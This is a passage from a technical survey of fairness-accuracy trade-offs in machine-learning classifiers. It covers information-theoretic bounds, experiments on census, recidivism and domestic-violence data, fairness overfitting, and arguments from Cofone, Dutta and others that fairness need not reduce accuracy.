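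The set of achievable pairs is convex. Given two representations, the bureau can randomly choose which one to send for each person and label it to show which was chosen. By changing the probabilities, it can achieve any pair on the straight line between the two representations' pairs.

Zhao and colleagues also find two points on the edge of this set exactly, assuming that the original data determine both the target and the group:

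- If Z reveals nothing about the group, the most it can reveal about the target is H(Y) − |b_1 − b_0| × H(S), where H is entropy and b_1 and b_0 are the base rates.
- If Z reveals everything about the target, the least it can reveal about the group is I(S;Y), the information that the target itself contains.

The opening example, in which 62 of 100 people in group 1 and 48 of 100 in group 0 would repay, meets the assumption. A bureau could send the bank only the repayment outcomes, which contain 0.993 bits about repayment per person and reveal 0.014 bits about the group. To hide the group completely, it could put 14 people in group 1 who would repay and 14 in group 0 who would default into a third category. The data would then contain 0.853 bits about repayment, so the bureau would give up 0.14 bits about repayment to hide 0.014 bits about the group.

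The bureau can reach every point on the straight line between these two points, but it may be able to do better, so the line is only an inner bound. If it merges seven people from each group instead of 14, the data contain 0.923 bits about repayment, halfway between the two extremes. Choosing between the extremes by coin toss would give the same information about repayment but reveal 0.007 bits about the group, while merging seven from each group reveals only 0.004.

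The line can still expose a poor representation. Zhao and colleagues show that some other representation is better whenever

I(S;Z) / I(S;Y) + H(Y|Z) / (|b_1 − b_0| × H(S)) > 1

where H(Y|Z) is the remaining uncertainty about the target. Giving everyone the same value of Z scores 7.1 in the opening example, and merging 14 pairs is indeed better, since it hides the group equally well and preserves far more about repayment. A score of 1 or less doesn't show that a representation is good, only that this test can't rule it out.

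They also write that hiding the group adds a loss of |b_1 − b_0| × H(S) even when the data don't determine the outcome. This can't be true of all data. For example, a lender that sees only applicants' groups has just 0.014 bits of information about repayment, so hiding the groups can't remove the 0.14 bits that the formula gives.

For numerical targets, Zhao and colleagues derive a formula for the whole frontier. It uses the share of variance that Z can explain instead of bits. Let ρ be the correlation between the target and the group variable, and let α be the share of the group's variance that Z may explain, up to ρ². Their formula simplifies to

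share of the target's variance explained ≤ (√((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)) + |ρ|√α)²

If the correlation between group and target is 0.5, a representation that hides the group completely can explain at most 75% of the variance in the target. If the representation is allowed to explain 5% of the variance in group membership, the limit rises to 91%. The formula gives the exact frontier when some representation reaches it, and otherwise gives an upper limit.

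### How the inputs shape the frontier

The lender's inputs also determine whether fairness helps one group at the other's expense or makes predictions worse for both. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm Design*, study this question for accuracy parity instead of demographic parity. They consider an algorithm fairer when the two groups' error rates are closer.

They call a set of inputs group-balanced if the rule that is best for each group gives that group a lower error rate than the other group. Making predictions more accurate for one group then makes them less accurate for the other, and fairness cannot justify a rule that is worse for both. Otherwise, the inputs are group-skewed, which can happen if one group's records are more reliable, for example because hospitals keep better data on high-income patients.

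The type in the example population is group-skewed. The best rule for both groups is to approve only type 1 applicants. Under this rule, the error rate is 0.14 in group 1 and 0.16 in the other group. A group-blind lender can narrow this difference only by refusing some type 1 applicants, which reduces accuracy more in group 1 because group 1 has more of them. If the lender refuses one in eight, the error rate rises to 0.20 in both groups.

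If the lender knew each applicant's group, it could instead refuse a few type 1 applicants in group 1 only, so that both groups have an error rate of 0.16. That is better for both groups than 0.20, but it still equalizes the rates only by making predictions worse for group 1.

Liang and colleagues then consider a regulator that controls the inputs while a lender chooses the most accurate rule. In the example, a regulator that wants equal error rates could have the bureau report one in eight type 1 applicants as type 2. The lender would refuse them without being told to. The researchers prove two results about banning an input completely:

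- Banning group membership makes every regulator worse off if the remaining inputs are group-balanced, whatever weight it gives to fairness. If they are group-skewed, at least one possible regulator loses nothing.
- If group membership is allowed, banning any other input that is relevant to the decision makes every regulator worse off.

These results assume that the regulator can blur the inputs in any way, including differently for each group. The second result can fail when using group membership is banned. Liang and colleagues give the example of university admissions in the United States, where a Supreme Court ruling prevents universities from using race. Under such a ban, some regulators might do best by excluding test scores altogether.

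### Estimating the frontier from a sample

A real lender has to estimate the probabilities behind these results, and under a fairness limit it also has to estimate each group's cut-off. Suppose it samples 500 people from group 0 and finds that 42% are type 1, when the true share is 40%, a difference of about one standard error. To approve 60% of the group, it will approve 31% of type 2 applicants instead of a third, leaving a gap of 0.014 between the group's actual approval rate and the target.

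*Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* proves that no method can avoid this kind of loss entirely. If the unconstrained rule already meets the limit, the lender only has to estimate repayment probabilities. If it doesn't, the unavoidable loss depends on whichever is harder to estimate, the probabilities or the cut-offs. As the sample grows, the paper's method reduces the loss as fast as any method can. When the researchers set the method's limit to zero on census data, the average gap was 0.008.

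The size of the smallest group in the sample matters most. Xian and colleagues prove that the remaining gap and the extra error from their adjustment both shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that size. The adjustment needs people's data and group labels but not their outcomes, so a lender can use data from applicants it never lent to.

Estimation can also change which group bears the errors. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) studies a single linear model that predicts a numerical outcome for two groups. Like Liang and colleagues, it defines fairness by the difference between the groups' errors, so its results don't apply directly to demographic parity. The designer chooses a weight for each group's squared error and minimizes the weighted average.

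Suppose the best slope for predicting the outcome from one input is 1 in group 1 and 0 in group 0, and the input's average square is 1 in both. With equal weights, the best shared slope is 0.5, which adds 0.25 to each group's squared error. If the designer estimates a slope of 0.6 instead, the added error falls to 0.16 in group 1 and rises to 0.36 in group 0. The average rises only from 0.25 to 0.26, so a designer who looks only at the average would hardly notice the much larger changes within each group. Fallah and colleagues find that, in large samples, estimation is about as likely to reduce a particular group's error as to increase it, at least when the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable.

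The best estimation method depends on what the designer knows about the inputs. Many lenders know the characteristics of all their applicants but have repayment records for only a few. They should estimate a separate model for each group, then combine the two models using what they know about how the inputs vary. The expected loss from estimation then doesn't depend on how different the groups are. If the lender also has to estimate how the inputs vary, it may choose the wrong compromise between the groups' models, and this matters more when the best models for the two groups are further apart.

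A lender that knows how the inputs vary should therefore sample more people from groups with a higher weight, noisier outcomes or more variable inputs. If group 1 has a weight of 0.9 and the groups are otherwise alike, the lender should sample nine times as many people from group 1 as from group 2. If it doesn't know how the inputs vary and the groups need very different models, it should sample closer to equal numbers from each group, even if their weights differ.

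However, equal samples don't guarantee that both groups lose the same amount of accuracy. In simulations with 30 people from each group, the group with more variable inputs lost more. When the inputs were equally variable, the groups lost about the same amount, even with 50 people from one and 30 from the other, because both groups share the model and any error in it. Estimation also pulled the results toward the middle of the frontier, so a designer who gave one group a very high weight got a model that favoured that group less than intended.

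Fallah and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that holds for every choice of weights at once, so a designer who prefers to see the whole frontier first can choose the weights after seeing the fitted models. The bound shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so collecting more data from one group can't make up for a small sample from the other.

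## Accuracy losses measured on real data

The minimum errors in the last section apply to a lender that knows the true probabilities. A trained model may lose more accuracy than the theoretical minimum because its training is imperfect. The most detailed figures come from experiments between 2017 and 2023. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest because methods have changed, but researchers still use some of the same datasets.

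### Adversarial training on census records

Zhao and Gordon tested their theory in 2019 on the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census. They used 30,162 people for training and 15,060 for testing. The task was to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, and the groups were men and women. The base rates were 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, and men made up about two-thirds of the data.

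The first model is an ordinary neural network trained to predict income. The others are the same network trained with an adversary that tries to infer gender from its last hidden layer, and they differ only in the weight on the adversary's loss. The table adds to the original results the floor on joint error, which is the difference in base rates minus the parity gap, and a rule that predicts a low income for everyone.

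| Weight on the adversary | Parity gap | Overall error | Joint error | Floor on joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.169 |
| Low income for everyone | 0 | 0.246 | 0.423 | 0.197 |

At weight 5, the adversary removed more than four-fifths of the gap, and the network made only nine more mistakes per 1,000 people. The joint error rose by 0.020 and the floor by 0.157. The floor could rise so much more because the ordinary network's joint error was already far above it.

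An increase of nine mistakes per 1,000 is more substantial when compared with the rule in the last row, which predicts a low income for everyone. That rule satisfies parity exactly, needs no data and is right about three-quarters of the time. The ordinary network makes 89 fewer mistakes per 1,000 than the rule, and the network at weight 5 makes 80 fewer, so near-parity removed about a tenth of the network's advantage. At weight 50, the network makes only 45 fewer mistakes per 1,000 than the rule, about half the ordinary network's advantage.

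Most of the extra error at weight 50 comes from the way the network was trained, not from parity itself. If a lender used the weight 5 network for a random seven-eighths of people and predicted a low income for the rest, the parity gap would be 0.028, the same as at weight 50, but the error would be 0.176 instead of 0.201. A researcher who reported only the weight 50 result would greatly overstate how much accuracy is lost to fairness.

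The difference between the groups' error rates hardly changed. It was 0.115 without the adversary, 0.106 at weight 5 and 0.112 at weight 50. Zhao and Gordon attribute the remaining difference to noise in the data and to differences between the best decision rules for men and women, both of which persist when gender is hidden.

### Measuring the cost of mistrust

McNamara and colleagues had already used the Adult data in 2017, along with records that the news organization ProPublica collected on 7,214 criminal offences in Broward County, Florida. In the Florida data, the target was whether a person reoffended within two years, and the two groups were African-Americans and everyone else. Their base rates were 0.587 and 0.439, respectively.

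In this experiment, the researchers measured the bank's loss directly. They cleaned the data without using the target, then trained new networks to estimate the target and group probabilities, once from the original data and once from the cleaned data. They put these estimates into Menon and Williamson's optimal rule to calculate the target risk, R_Y, and the cost of mistrust.

They published the results as plots. As the encoder put more weight on hiding the group, R_Y rose only slightly on both datasets, and less on Adult than on the other. They concluded that hiding the group may have little effect on accuracy when the data contain other good predictors that are uncorrelated with the group.

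That is plausible, but the small rise on Adult also has a simpler explanation, which is that R_Y had little room to increase. With equal weights on the two kinds of mistake, R_Y is half the error rate, so predicting a low income for everyone gives an R_Y of only 0.12. If their network was about as accurate as Zhao and Gordon's, its R_Y started near 0.08, and losing all useful information would have raised it by only 0.04. In the Florida data, where 51% of people reoffended, the best constant prediction has an R_Y of 0.24, so R_Y had more room to rise.

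The cost of mistrust also rose with λ. This is harder to interpret, because λ stands for both the encoder's weight on hiding the group and the fairness weight in the combined risk, and the paper doesn't give separate values. The measured cost also includes the networks' learning errors as well as the effect of cleaning.

In 2019, the same researchers cleaned the same two datasets but did not predict either target. They measured the reconstruction error as a proxy for the cost of mistrust, since the upper bound on that cost depends on it. They used the share of people whose data moved by more than a tenth of the average length of a data point as a proxy for the cost to individual fairness. Both proxies rose with λ, while the estimated limits on an adversary's parity gap and disparate impact tightened.

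The experiment shows what a credit bureau could report without repayment records, as intended. The researchers did not estimate l_Y, which the upper bound requires, so the results do not show how much accuracy a bank would lose.

### Two Australian case studies

Researchers at the Australian National University applied the same kind of encoder to 14,776 records of domestic violence offenders in New South Wales. They used logistic regression to predict another domestic violence offence within 24 months, and defined the groups by Indigenous status. The 11 inputs included age, previous convictions and how disadvantaged the offender's postcode was. They used half of the records for training.

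The accuracy measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares the original data, including Indigenous status, with cleaned data at λ = 10. Every row except the last gives average predicted probabilities of reoffending.

| | Original data | Cleaned data |
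|---|---|---|
| All Indigenous offenders | 14.9% | 8.3% |
| All non-Indigenous offenders | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| Indigenous non-reoffenders | 14.3% | 8.1% |
| Non-Indigenous non-reoffenders | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| Indigenous reoffenders | 18.3% | 9.7% |
| Non-Indigenous reoffenders | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.62 |

With the original data, the average predictions were close to the observed reoffending rates of 14.6% and 6.5%. But the model gave Indigenous people who did not reoffend a higher average risk than non-Indigenous people who did. Deleting the column for Indigenous status reduced the differences between the groups, but much of them remained until the data was cleaned, which almost eliminated them.

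Cleaning also made the model worse at distinguishing reoffenders from non-reoffenders within each group. The difference between their average scores fell from 4.0 to 1.6 percentage points among Indigenous offenders and from 3.8 to 1.7 among non-Indigenous offenders. The unequal base rates don't fully explain this loss. By Matsui Smola and Smola's inequality, the small differences that remained between the groups were compatible with a separation of nearly nine points, more than the original model had. The encoder didn't use the target, so it couldn't identify which details were useful for predicting reoffending.

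These accuracy losses harm non-Indigenous offenders who would not reoffend, because their predicted risk rose. They also harm reoffenders' potential victims, because the reoffenders' predicted risk fell. It fell most for Indigenous reoffenders, whose potential victims are more likely to be Indigenous themselves.

The second case study used data on 8,498 students who entered the university between 2011 and 2017. The model predicted whether a student would fail at least one first-year course, and the groups compared were men and women. With the original data, the model gave men a higher average probability of failing than women, both among students who went on to fail a course and among those who didn't. If the university had used these predictions to offer academic support, it might have offered too much to men who didn't need it and too little to women who did.

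Removing the gender column reduced the difference between the predictions for men and women, and cleaning the data brought them much closer together, especially among students who passed everything. However, the average predicted probability of failing rose somewhat for students who passed and fell somewhat for students who failed. The mistakes were spread more evenly between men and women, but the predictions were less accurate overall.

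### Adjusting decisions by group

Xian and colleagues (2023) tested their group-aware post-processing method on Adult, on a newer census dataset with 1.6 million people, on a dataset about crime in different communities, and on predicting people's occupations from their biographies. They used BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each biography into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They then trained a logistic regression on the embeddings.

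Their method controlled the parity gap almost exactly when there was plenty of data. It reached smaller gaps than FairProjection and was more accurate at the same gap. FairProjection was the only other method they knew of that could adjust decisions for several groups and several outcomes. The advantage was clearest on tasks with many outcomes, such as the biographies.

Some gap remained even at the strictest setting, particularly when the researchers used the newer census data to predict five income bands for five racial categories. They suspect the main reason was too little data on the smaller groups.

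A group-blind lender can't use these results to predict its own accuracy loss, because parity can add several times as much error for such a lender. Adjusting decisions also leaves the embeddings unchanged, so anyone else who obtains them can still infer just as much about people's groups.

### Experiments since 2025

Recent methods often start from a large pretrained model's embeddings and try to make them fair. *FairSplit* (2026) divides the embedding into parts and adds a penalty for statistical dependence on the group. Across five pretrained encoders, whose embeddings contained between 512 and 2,048 numbers per image, it reduced the parity gap by 45% to 56% on one dataset of face images and by 38% to 65% on another.

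The loss of usefulness varied from one encoder to another, so no single figure describes the accuracy lost by making pretrained embeddings fair. The researchers attribute the fairer predictions to dividing the embedding and applying the penalty together. The size of the embedding did not account for the improvement.

Reductions of this size can still leave a substantial disparity. For example, a 56% reduction shrinks a gap of 0.20 to about 0.09. In Zhao and Gordon's older experiment, the adversary at weight 5 reduced the gap by 83%, but the data and task were too different to show which method is better.

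Pretraining is also used for tabular data, the kind a lender would use. A tabular foundation model learns from many tables in advance so that it can make predictions for a new one with little or no further training. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds fairness into pretraining. The researchers pretrained versions of their model with four fairness weights from 0.1 to 25 and compared them with classical methods and other recent models on census tasks and 12 other fairness tasks.

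The best available combinations of accuracy and fairness lay close to a straight line, so each further reduction in unfairness lowered accuracy by about the same amount. This is consistent with the theory, in which the trade-off can stay constant or worsen, but not improve, as the limit on unfairness gets stricter. FairPFN, an earlier fair model, had the lowest AUC in the comparison, 0.695. It also offers only one combination of accuracy and fairness, whereas the new model lets the user choose how to weight the two for each application.

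Other recent experiments still use the 1994 census data, known as Adult. *Expressive Score-Based Priors for Distribution Matching with Geometry-Preserving Regularization* (2025) reports a parity gap close to zero on these data while maintaining accuracy. It also reports higher accuracy at the same gap than four earlier methods, including Madras and colleagues' adversarial method. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error does not rule out such a result, because their ordinary network already made more mistakes on these data than exact parity requires.

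*FairContrast* (2025) covers a health dataset, a German credit dataset and Adult. On the credit data, its method was the most accurate among those with parity gaps up to 0.05. Two older methods reached smaller gaps but lost a lot of accuracy. Similarly, at weight 50 on Adult, the last small improvement in fairness came with a large increase in error.

The recent results suggest that a lender can often remove much of the parity gap with a modest loss of accuracy, and that the loss depends heavily on the method when the gap is already small. They don't support a general figure, such as a two-percentage-point loss of accuracy for achieving parity.

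### Why reported losses are hard to compare

One reason a measured loss of accuracy can be small is that one outcome may be very rare. In the New South Wales data, about 8% of people reoffended, so a model that predicts that nobody will reoffend is right about 92% of the time and treats both groups identically. A method could therefore destroy all the useful information in these data with little or no drop in the share of correct predictions. AUC would show this loss of information, because a model that gives everyone the same score has an AUC of 0.5, however rare the outcome is.

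Balanced accuracy can also make the loss look larger. Balanced accuracy fell by 13 percentage points in Shen and colleagues' experiment on census records, while Zhao and Gordon reduced the parity gap by a similar amount and lost less than one percentage point of ordinary accuracy. The different measures probably explain part of this difference in results, because only about a quarter of people in the Adult data have high incomes, yet they count for half of balanced accuracy. Shen and colleagues also trained their encoder without the target, while Zhao and Gordon trained their network to predict income, which may explain another part.

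The measured loss also depends on the baseline. Zhao and Gordon compared each network with an otherwise identical one that had no adversary, which isolates the adversary's effect. With a weaker baseline that had an error rate of 0.17, the measured loss at weight 5 would have been negative. Comparisons between fairness methods avoid this problem, but they don't measure the loss itself. Xian and colleagues' advantage over FairProjection, for instance, shows which method a lender should prefer, but not how much accuracy the lender would give up by using it.

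Researchers also measure the gap between groups in different ways. The domestic violence study compared average predicted probabilities, while Zhao and Gordon compared decisions. The two measures can give very different results. If everyone in group 1 has a score of 0.51 and everyone in group 0 has a score of 0.49, the average scores differ by only 0.02, but with a cut-off of 0.5, everyone in group 1 is approved and no one in group 0 is. *FairSplit* reports gaps in both the classifier's raw scores and its decisions, so readers can check whether the two differ.

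Finally, results vary between training runs, and there is no standard way to summarize them. *FairContrast* reports the average accuracy over five runs but the largest parity gap. Reporting the largest gap is cautious and suits a regulator who wants to know how unfair a model might be, but it puts the method at a disadvantage against one whose researchers report the average gap.

### Fairness that doesn't carry over to new data

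A model can also satisfy a fairness limit on its training data but violate it on new people. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) define fairness overfitting as the expected gap on new data minus the gap on the training data. They tested for it in neural networks trained on ProPublica's Florida records, usually called COMPAS after the risk assessment software ProPublica was investigating.

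Every method tested treated the groups more equally on the training data than on new data, especially when samples were small. Some fairness methods overfitted in this way slightly less than ordinary training did, but others overfitted more, in some cases twice as much. Such overfitting is possible because a flexible network can learn to equalize decisions for the people in the training data without learning a rule that treats the groups alike in general.

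Their theory relates the problem to group sizes. Let n_1 and n_0 be the numbers of people from each group in the training data. Replacing one person can change the measured gap by at most

1/(n_1 + 2) + 1/(n_0 + 2)

where adding 2 prevents division by zero if a group is empty. With 125 people from each group, this is 0.016. With 200 from one group and 50 from the other, it is 0.024, although the total is the same. If we call this quantity s and the total number of people n, the simplest version of their bound is

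expected fairness overfitting ≤ √( (n/2) × E[s²] × I )

Here I is the mutual information between the trained model and the inputs and groups in its training data. It measures how much the model has memorized about the people it was trained on. It leaves out the target because the parity gap doesn't depend on it. For equalized odds, the bound depends instead on the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome, such as women who reoffended, which may contain very few people even in a large dataset.

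Laakom and colleagues tried a simple remedy suggested by the theory, drawing half of each small batch of training data from each group. The table shows the parity gap on new data for two fairness methods, with gender as the group. DiffDP penalizes the gap directly, and HSIC penalizes statistical dependence between predictions and group.

| | 250 training samples | 1,000 training samples | 2,500 training samples |
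|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| DiffDP, balanced batches | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| HSIC | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.098 |
| HSIC, balanced batches | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.008 |

Balancing reduced DiffDP's gap by a quarter with 250 samples and by almost 90% with 2,500. It reduced the gap of another method, Prejudice Remover, much less, leaving it above 0.10. When the groups were defined by race, balancing reduced the gaps of DiffDP and HSIC by about 70% at the largest sample size.

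Overfitting probably doesn't fully explain these improvements. An overfitted model should become fairer on new data as the sample grows, as DiffDP did. But without balancing, HSIC's gap was about 0.10 at every sample size, which suggests the penalty was too weak to remove the gap even from the training data. Balanced batches may have made the penalty more effective by giving it more examples from the smaller group. The comparison covers only the parity gap, so it doesn't show whether the fairer models were less accurate.

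In a reported trade-off, both accuracy and the parity gap have to be measured on people whose data was not used to train the model. A lender that chose its fairness weight using the training data could lose accuracy and still exceed the regulator's limit on the parity gap.

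## When fairness need not lower accuracy

Most of the accuracy losses in earlier sections come from requiring demographic parity. Errors are also measured against recorded outcomes, and the lender is assumed to use its model on the same kind of people it was trained on. Critics of the claim that fairness generally lowers accuracy have challenged each of these choices.

### Criteria that a perfect predictor satisfies

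Equalized odds and accuracy parity, unlike demographic parity, allow a perfect predictor even when base rates differ between groups. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, the law professor Cofone (2025) concludes that criteria such as equalized odds can't conflict with accuracy, since they compare how accurate a model is for each group.

A fairness criterion that allows perfect accuracy can still reduce the accuracy of an imperfect lender. In the example population, accuracy parity raises the lowest error rate a group-blind lender can achieve from 0.15 to 0.20. Equal error rates can also be high. Approving everyone in that population satisfies equalized odds with an error rate of 0.45.

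Cofone also points to research on model multiplicity, which has found that many models are often equally accurate but treat groups differently. A lender can choose a fairer one without losing accuracy. For example, if 30% of type 1 and 50% of type 2 would repay, approving only type 2 and refusing everyone both have an error rate of 0.40, but only refusing everyone closes the parity gap. Choosing a fairer model this way works when many people are close to the cut-off, or when the lender's current model is less accurate than it could be. It doesn't help in the example population, where both types are far from the cut-off and the lender already uses the best rule.

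### When the groups' error rates must be close

Zhao and Gordon proved that hiding the group can help to equalize error rates under certain conditions. For any rule,

|e_1 − e_0| ≤ n_1 + n_0 + d_TV(X) + D

As before, e_1 and e_0 are the two groups' error rates, and d_TV is the total variation distance, here between the groups' original data. n_1 and n_0 are the lowest error rates any rule can achieve in each group, which measure how noisy the outcomes are. D is the share of people for whom the two groups' best rules disagree, in whichever group that share is smaller. If outcomes are nearly noiseless, the groups' data look alike, and the same rule is best for both groups, then every rule has similar error rates in both.

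The proof compares the rule with each group's best rule. In each group, the rule's error rate is within the noise of the share of people on whom it disagrees with that group's best rule. These shares differ between the groups by at most d_TV(X) if both groups have the same best rule, and by at most d_TV(X) + D if they have different ones.

In the example population, n_1 is 0.14, n_0 is 0.16, d_TV(X) is 0.20 and D is 0, so the limit is 0.50. The error rates of any rule that uses only the type differ by at most 0.14.

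Cleaning the data may not tighten the limit. Merging the two types reduces the distance between the groups' data to zero, but it raises the noise to 0.38 in group 1 and 0.48 in group 0. The best rule for group 1 is now to approve everyone, and the best rule for group 0 is to refuse everyone, so the two rules give opposite decisions for every person. The limit rises to 1.86, which is too high to rule anything out.

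Unequal base rates also restrict how tight the limit can be. A rule that refuses everyone has an error rate in each group equal to that group's base rate. The theorem applies to this rule too, so its limit on the difference in error rates must be at least the difference in base rates. When base rates differ, the three conditions therefore cannot all hold exactly. In Zhao and Gordon's census data, the base rates differed by 0.197, but the ordinary network's error rates differed by only 0.115, so the theorem could not have guaranteed a smaller difference.

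### Accuracy and total unfairness

In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) prove that greater accuracy reduces a particular total of unfairness. They consider a score that estimates each person's probability of having Y = 1 and is calibrated overall. For instance, 70% of the people who score 0.7 have Y = 1, although the share may differ between the groups.

They measure two kinds of unfairness. Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome, so it is a measure of how far the score departs from equalized odds. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' outcomes among people with the same score. Both are weighted averages that give more weight to outcomes or scores that are common and shared by both groups. For a yes-or-no target,

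imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (group 1's share of people with Y = 1 − group 1's share of people with Y = 0)

The proof uses covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together. The covariance between target and group is π_S(1 − π_S) times the difference in base rates, which no score can change. Elzayn and Goldin split it into miscalibration and the covariance between score and group. They then split the second part into imbalance and a remainder, which equals the original covariance times the share of the target's variance that the score explains. Imbalance and miscalibration therefore add up to

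π_S (1 − π_S) × (difference in base rates) × (share of the target's variance left unexplained)

The next table compares three scores for the example population.

| | Score based on type | Same score for everyone | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.125 | 0.248 | 0 |
| Imbalance | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Total | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Parity gap with a cut-off of 1/2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.14 |

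Giving everyone the same score closes the parity gap but doubles the total, because people with the same score repay at different rates depending on their group. Perfect prediction removes imbalance and miscalibration but leaves a parity gap. The total does not include the parity gap, so the identity is compatible with the minimum error under parity.

A lower total is not always fairer, because the two kinds of unfairness can each be positive or negative, and a large imbalance in favour of one group can cancel a large miscalibration in the other direction. For yes-or-no decisions, the identity also measures accuracy by how much information a decision gives about the target. In the example, approving only type 2 has an error rate of 0.85, but it gives as much information about repayment as approving only type 1, so the two rules have the same total.

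Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. As they gave their models more inputs, the mean squared error fell, and the total fell by close to the predicted amount. Existing fairness methods that reduced either imbalance or miscalibration tended to increase the other, and they often raised the total by making predictions less accurate. In COMPAS, reducing the imbalance among people who reoffended increased it among people who did not.

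The link between accuracy and the total can fail when the target is a number. Suppose a target is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a score gives 25 to everyone in the lower half and 75 to everyone in the upper half. Group 1 makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half the groups have the same distribution. The score then has no imbalance or miscalibration, even though it is imperfect and the groups have very different averages.

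### Limits on equal error rates

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, studies how evenly a rule's mistakes, or any other costs, can fall on a subgroup and everyone else. Let r be the average cost outside the subgroup divided by the average cost inside it, so r = 1 means equal costs. If r is at most 1,

overall cost ≥ r × (lowest possible cost in the subgroup)

If all groups have the same average cost, that cost can't be lower than any group's minimum. In the example population, the lowest possible error rate in group 0 is 0.16, so a group-aware lender with equal error rates must have an overall error rate of at least 0.16. It can achieve 0.16, so accuracy parity adds one percentage point of error.

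Unavoidable mistakes create a trade-off only when they are more common in one group. If the lowest possible error rate were 0.15 in both groups, the most accurate group-aware rule would already have equal error rates, contrary to Than's description of the theorem as showing that "any decision rule is either bad or unfair". The theorem also doesn't limit demographic parity. Expressing parity in this framework requires counting each approval as a loss, and refusing everyone reduces that loss to zero.

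A second theorem concerns learning from a finite sample when a perfect rule exists. For any learning method and sample size, Than constructs a population in which the expected value of r is at least 1/4. The calculation replaces very small costs in the denominator with a fixed minimum. Equality means r = 1, so this bound doesn't rule out equal treatment.

The construction divides people outside the subgroup into at least twice as many types as there are people in the sample, and assigns each type's outcome by coin toss. At least half the types are missing from the sample, and the learner is wrong about half of those types on average, so the error rate outside the subgroup is at least 1/4. Than concludes that strict fairness can require exponentially more data. But learning is just as hard in these populations without any fairness requirement, so the theorem doesn't show that fairness makes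 learning harder.

A third theorem replaces the lowest possible cost with the lowest cost that the lender's type of model can achieve. Suppose a lender can use only one income cut-off, but repayment in group 0 is unrelated to income. More data won't make the predictions accurate for group 0, so the lender can equalize the error rates only by making predictions worse for group 1. A more flexible model might reduce the disparity without making predictions worse for group 1.

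### Biased records

Cofone mainly argues that accuracy is only as meaningful as the outcome a model predicts. Courts want to know who will reoffend, but their data usually record who was rearrested. According to Cofone, a meta-analysis found that Black suspects are consistently more likely to be arrested than white suspects. A model that predicts rearrest perfectly may therefore overstate the chance that Black defendants will reoffend. Employers have a similar problem when they want to know who would do a job well but have data only on past hiring.

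The opening example shows how this can remove the loss of accuracy that parity causes. According to the records, 62 of 100 people in group 1 and 48 of 100 in group 0 would repay. Suppose 62 in group 0 would actually repay, but the records wrongly list 14 of them as defaulters. A lender that approves exactly the people who would actually repay satisfies parity and makes no real mistakes, although 14 of its approvals look like mistakes when compared with the records.

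The lower bound on error still holds for the recorded outcomes, so the joint error measured against them must be at least 0.14. For the true outcomes, the bound is zero because their base rates are equal. If the true base rates differed, parity would still force some real mistakes. Cofone cites evidence that Black and white people commit violent crimes at similar rates after adjusting for factors such as socioeconomic conditions. Similar adjusted rates wouldn't be enough to remove the bound, which depends on the unadjusted rates.

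Parity doesn't necessarily correct the mistakes that biased records cause, either. Suppose the lender has only the records and approves 14 of group 0's 52 recorded defaulters at random to reach parity. On average, about four of them would repay and ten would default. The lender still refuses about ten others who would repay, so it makes about 20 real mistakes, compared with 14 if it had followed the records. To improve accuracy, it must know which records of default are likely to be wrong.

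Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, report empirical evidence that fairness constraints can improve decisions. This can happen when the constraints mainly change decisions based on wrong records. A court would need independent evidence about reoffending to know whether this was happening.

### Ideal data

Inputs can be biased even when the recorded outcomes are correct. Dutta, Wei and colleagues study this case in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2020. They assume that a disadvantaged group's data are noisier, which makes it harder to distinguish qualified from unqualified applicants in that group.

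In their example, applicants take a test. Qualified applicants score 4 on average in both groups, while unqualified applicants score 0 on average in group 1 and 1 in group 0. Scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is qualified. The most accurate cut-off is halfway between the two averages, which is 2 for group 1 and 2.5 for group 0. (The paper gives 1.5 for group 0, which appears to be a slip.)

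With these cut-offs, the employer rejects 2.3% of qualified applicants in group 1 and 6.7% in group 0. It can achieve equal opportunity by lowering group 0's cut-off to 2, but it would then accept more unqualified applicants.

| Group 0's data and cut-off | Qualified applicants rejected | Unqualified applicants accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual scores, cut-off of 2.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
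| Actual scores, cut-off of 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Ideal scores, cut-off of 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The last row gives ideal scores, in which unqualified applicants in group 0 average 0, as they do in group 1. With these scores, the cut-off of 2 is both fair and the most accurate. Dutta and colleagues prove that such ideal distributions always exist in their setting. They measure accuracy with Chernoff information, which approximates how easily the best rule can distinguish two distributions. The fair rule that loses accuracy on the actual data is optimal on the ideal data, where group 0 is as easy to classify as group 1.

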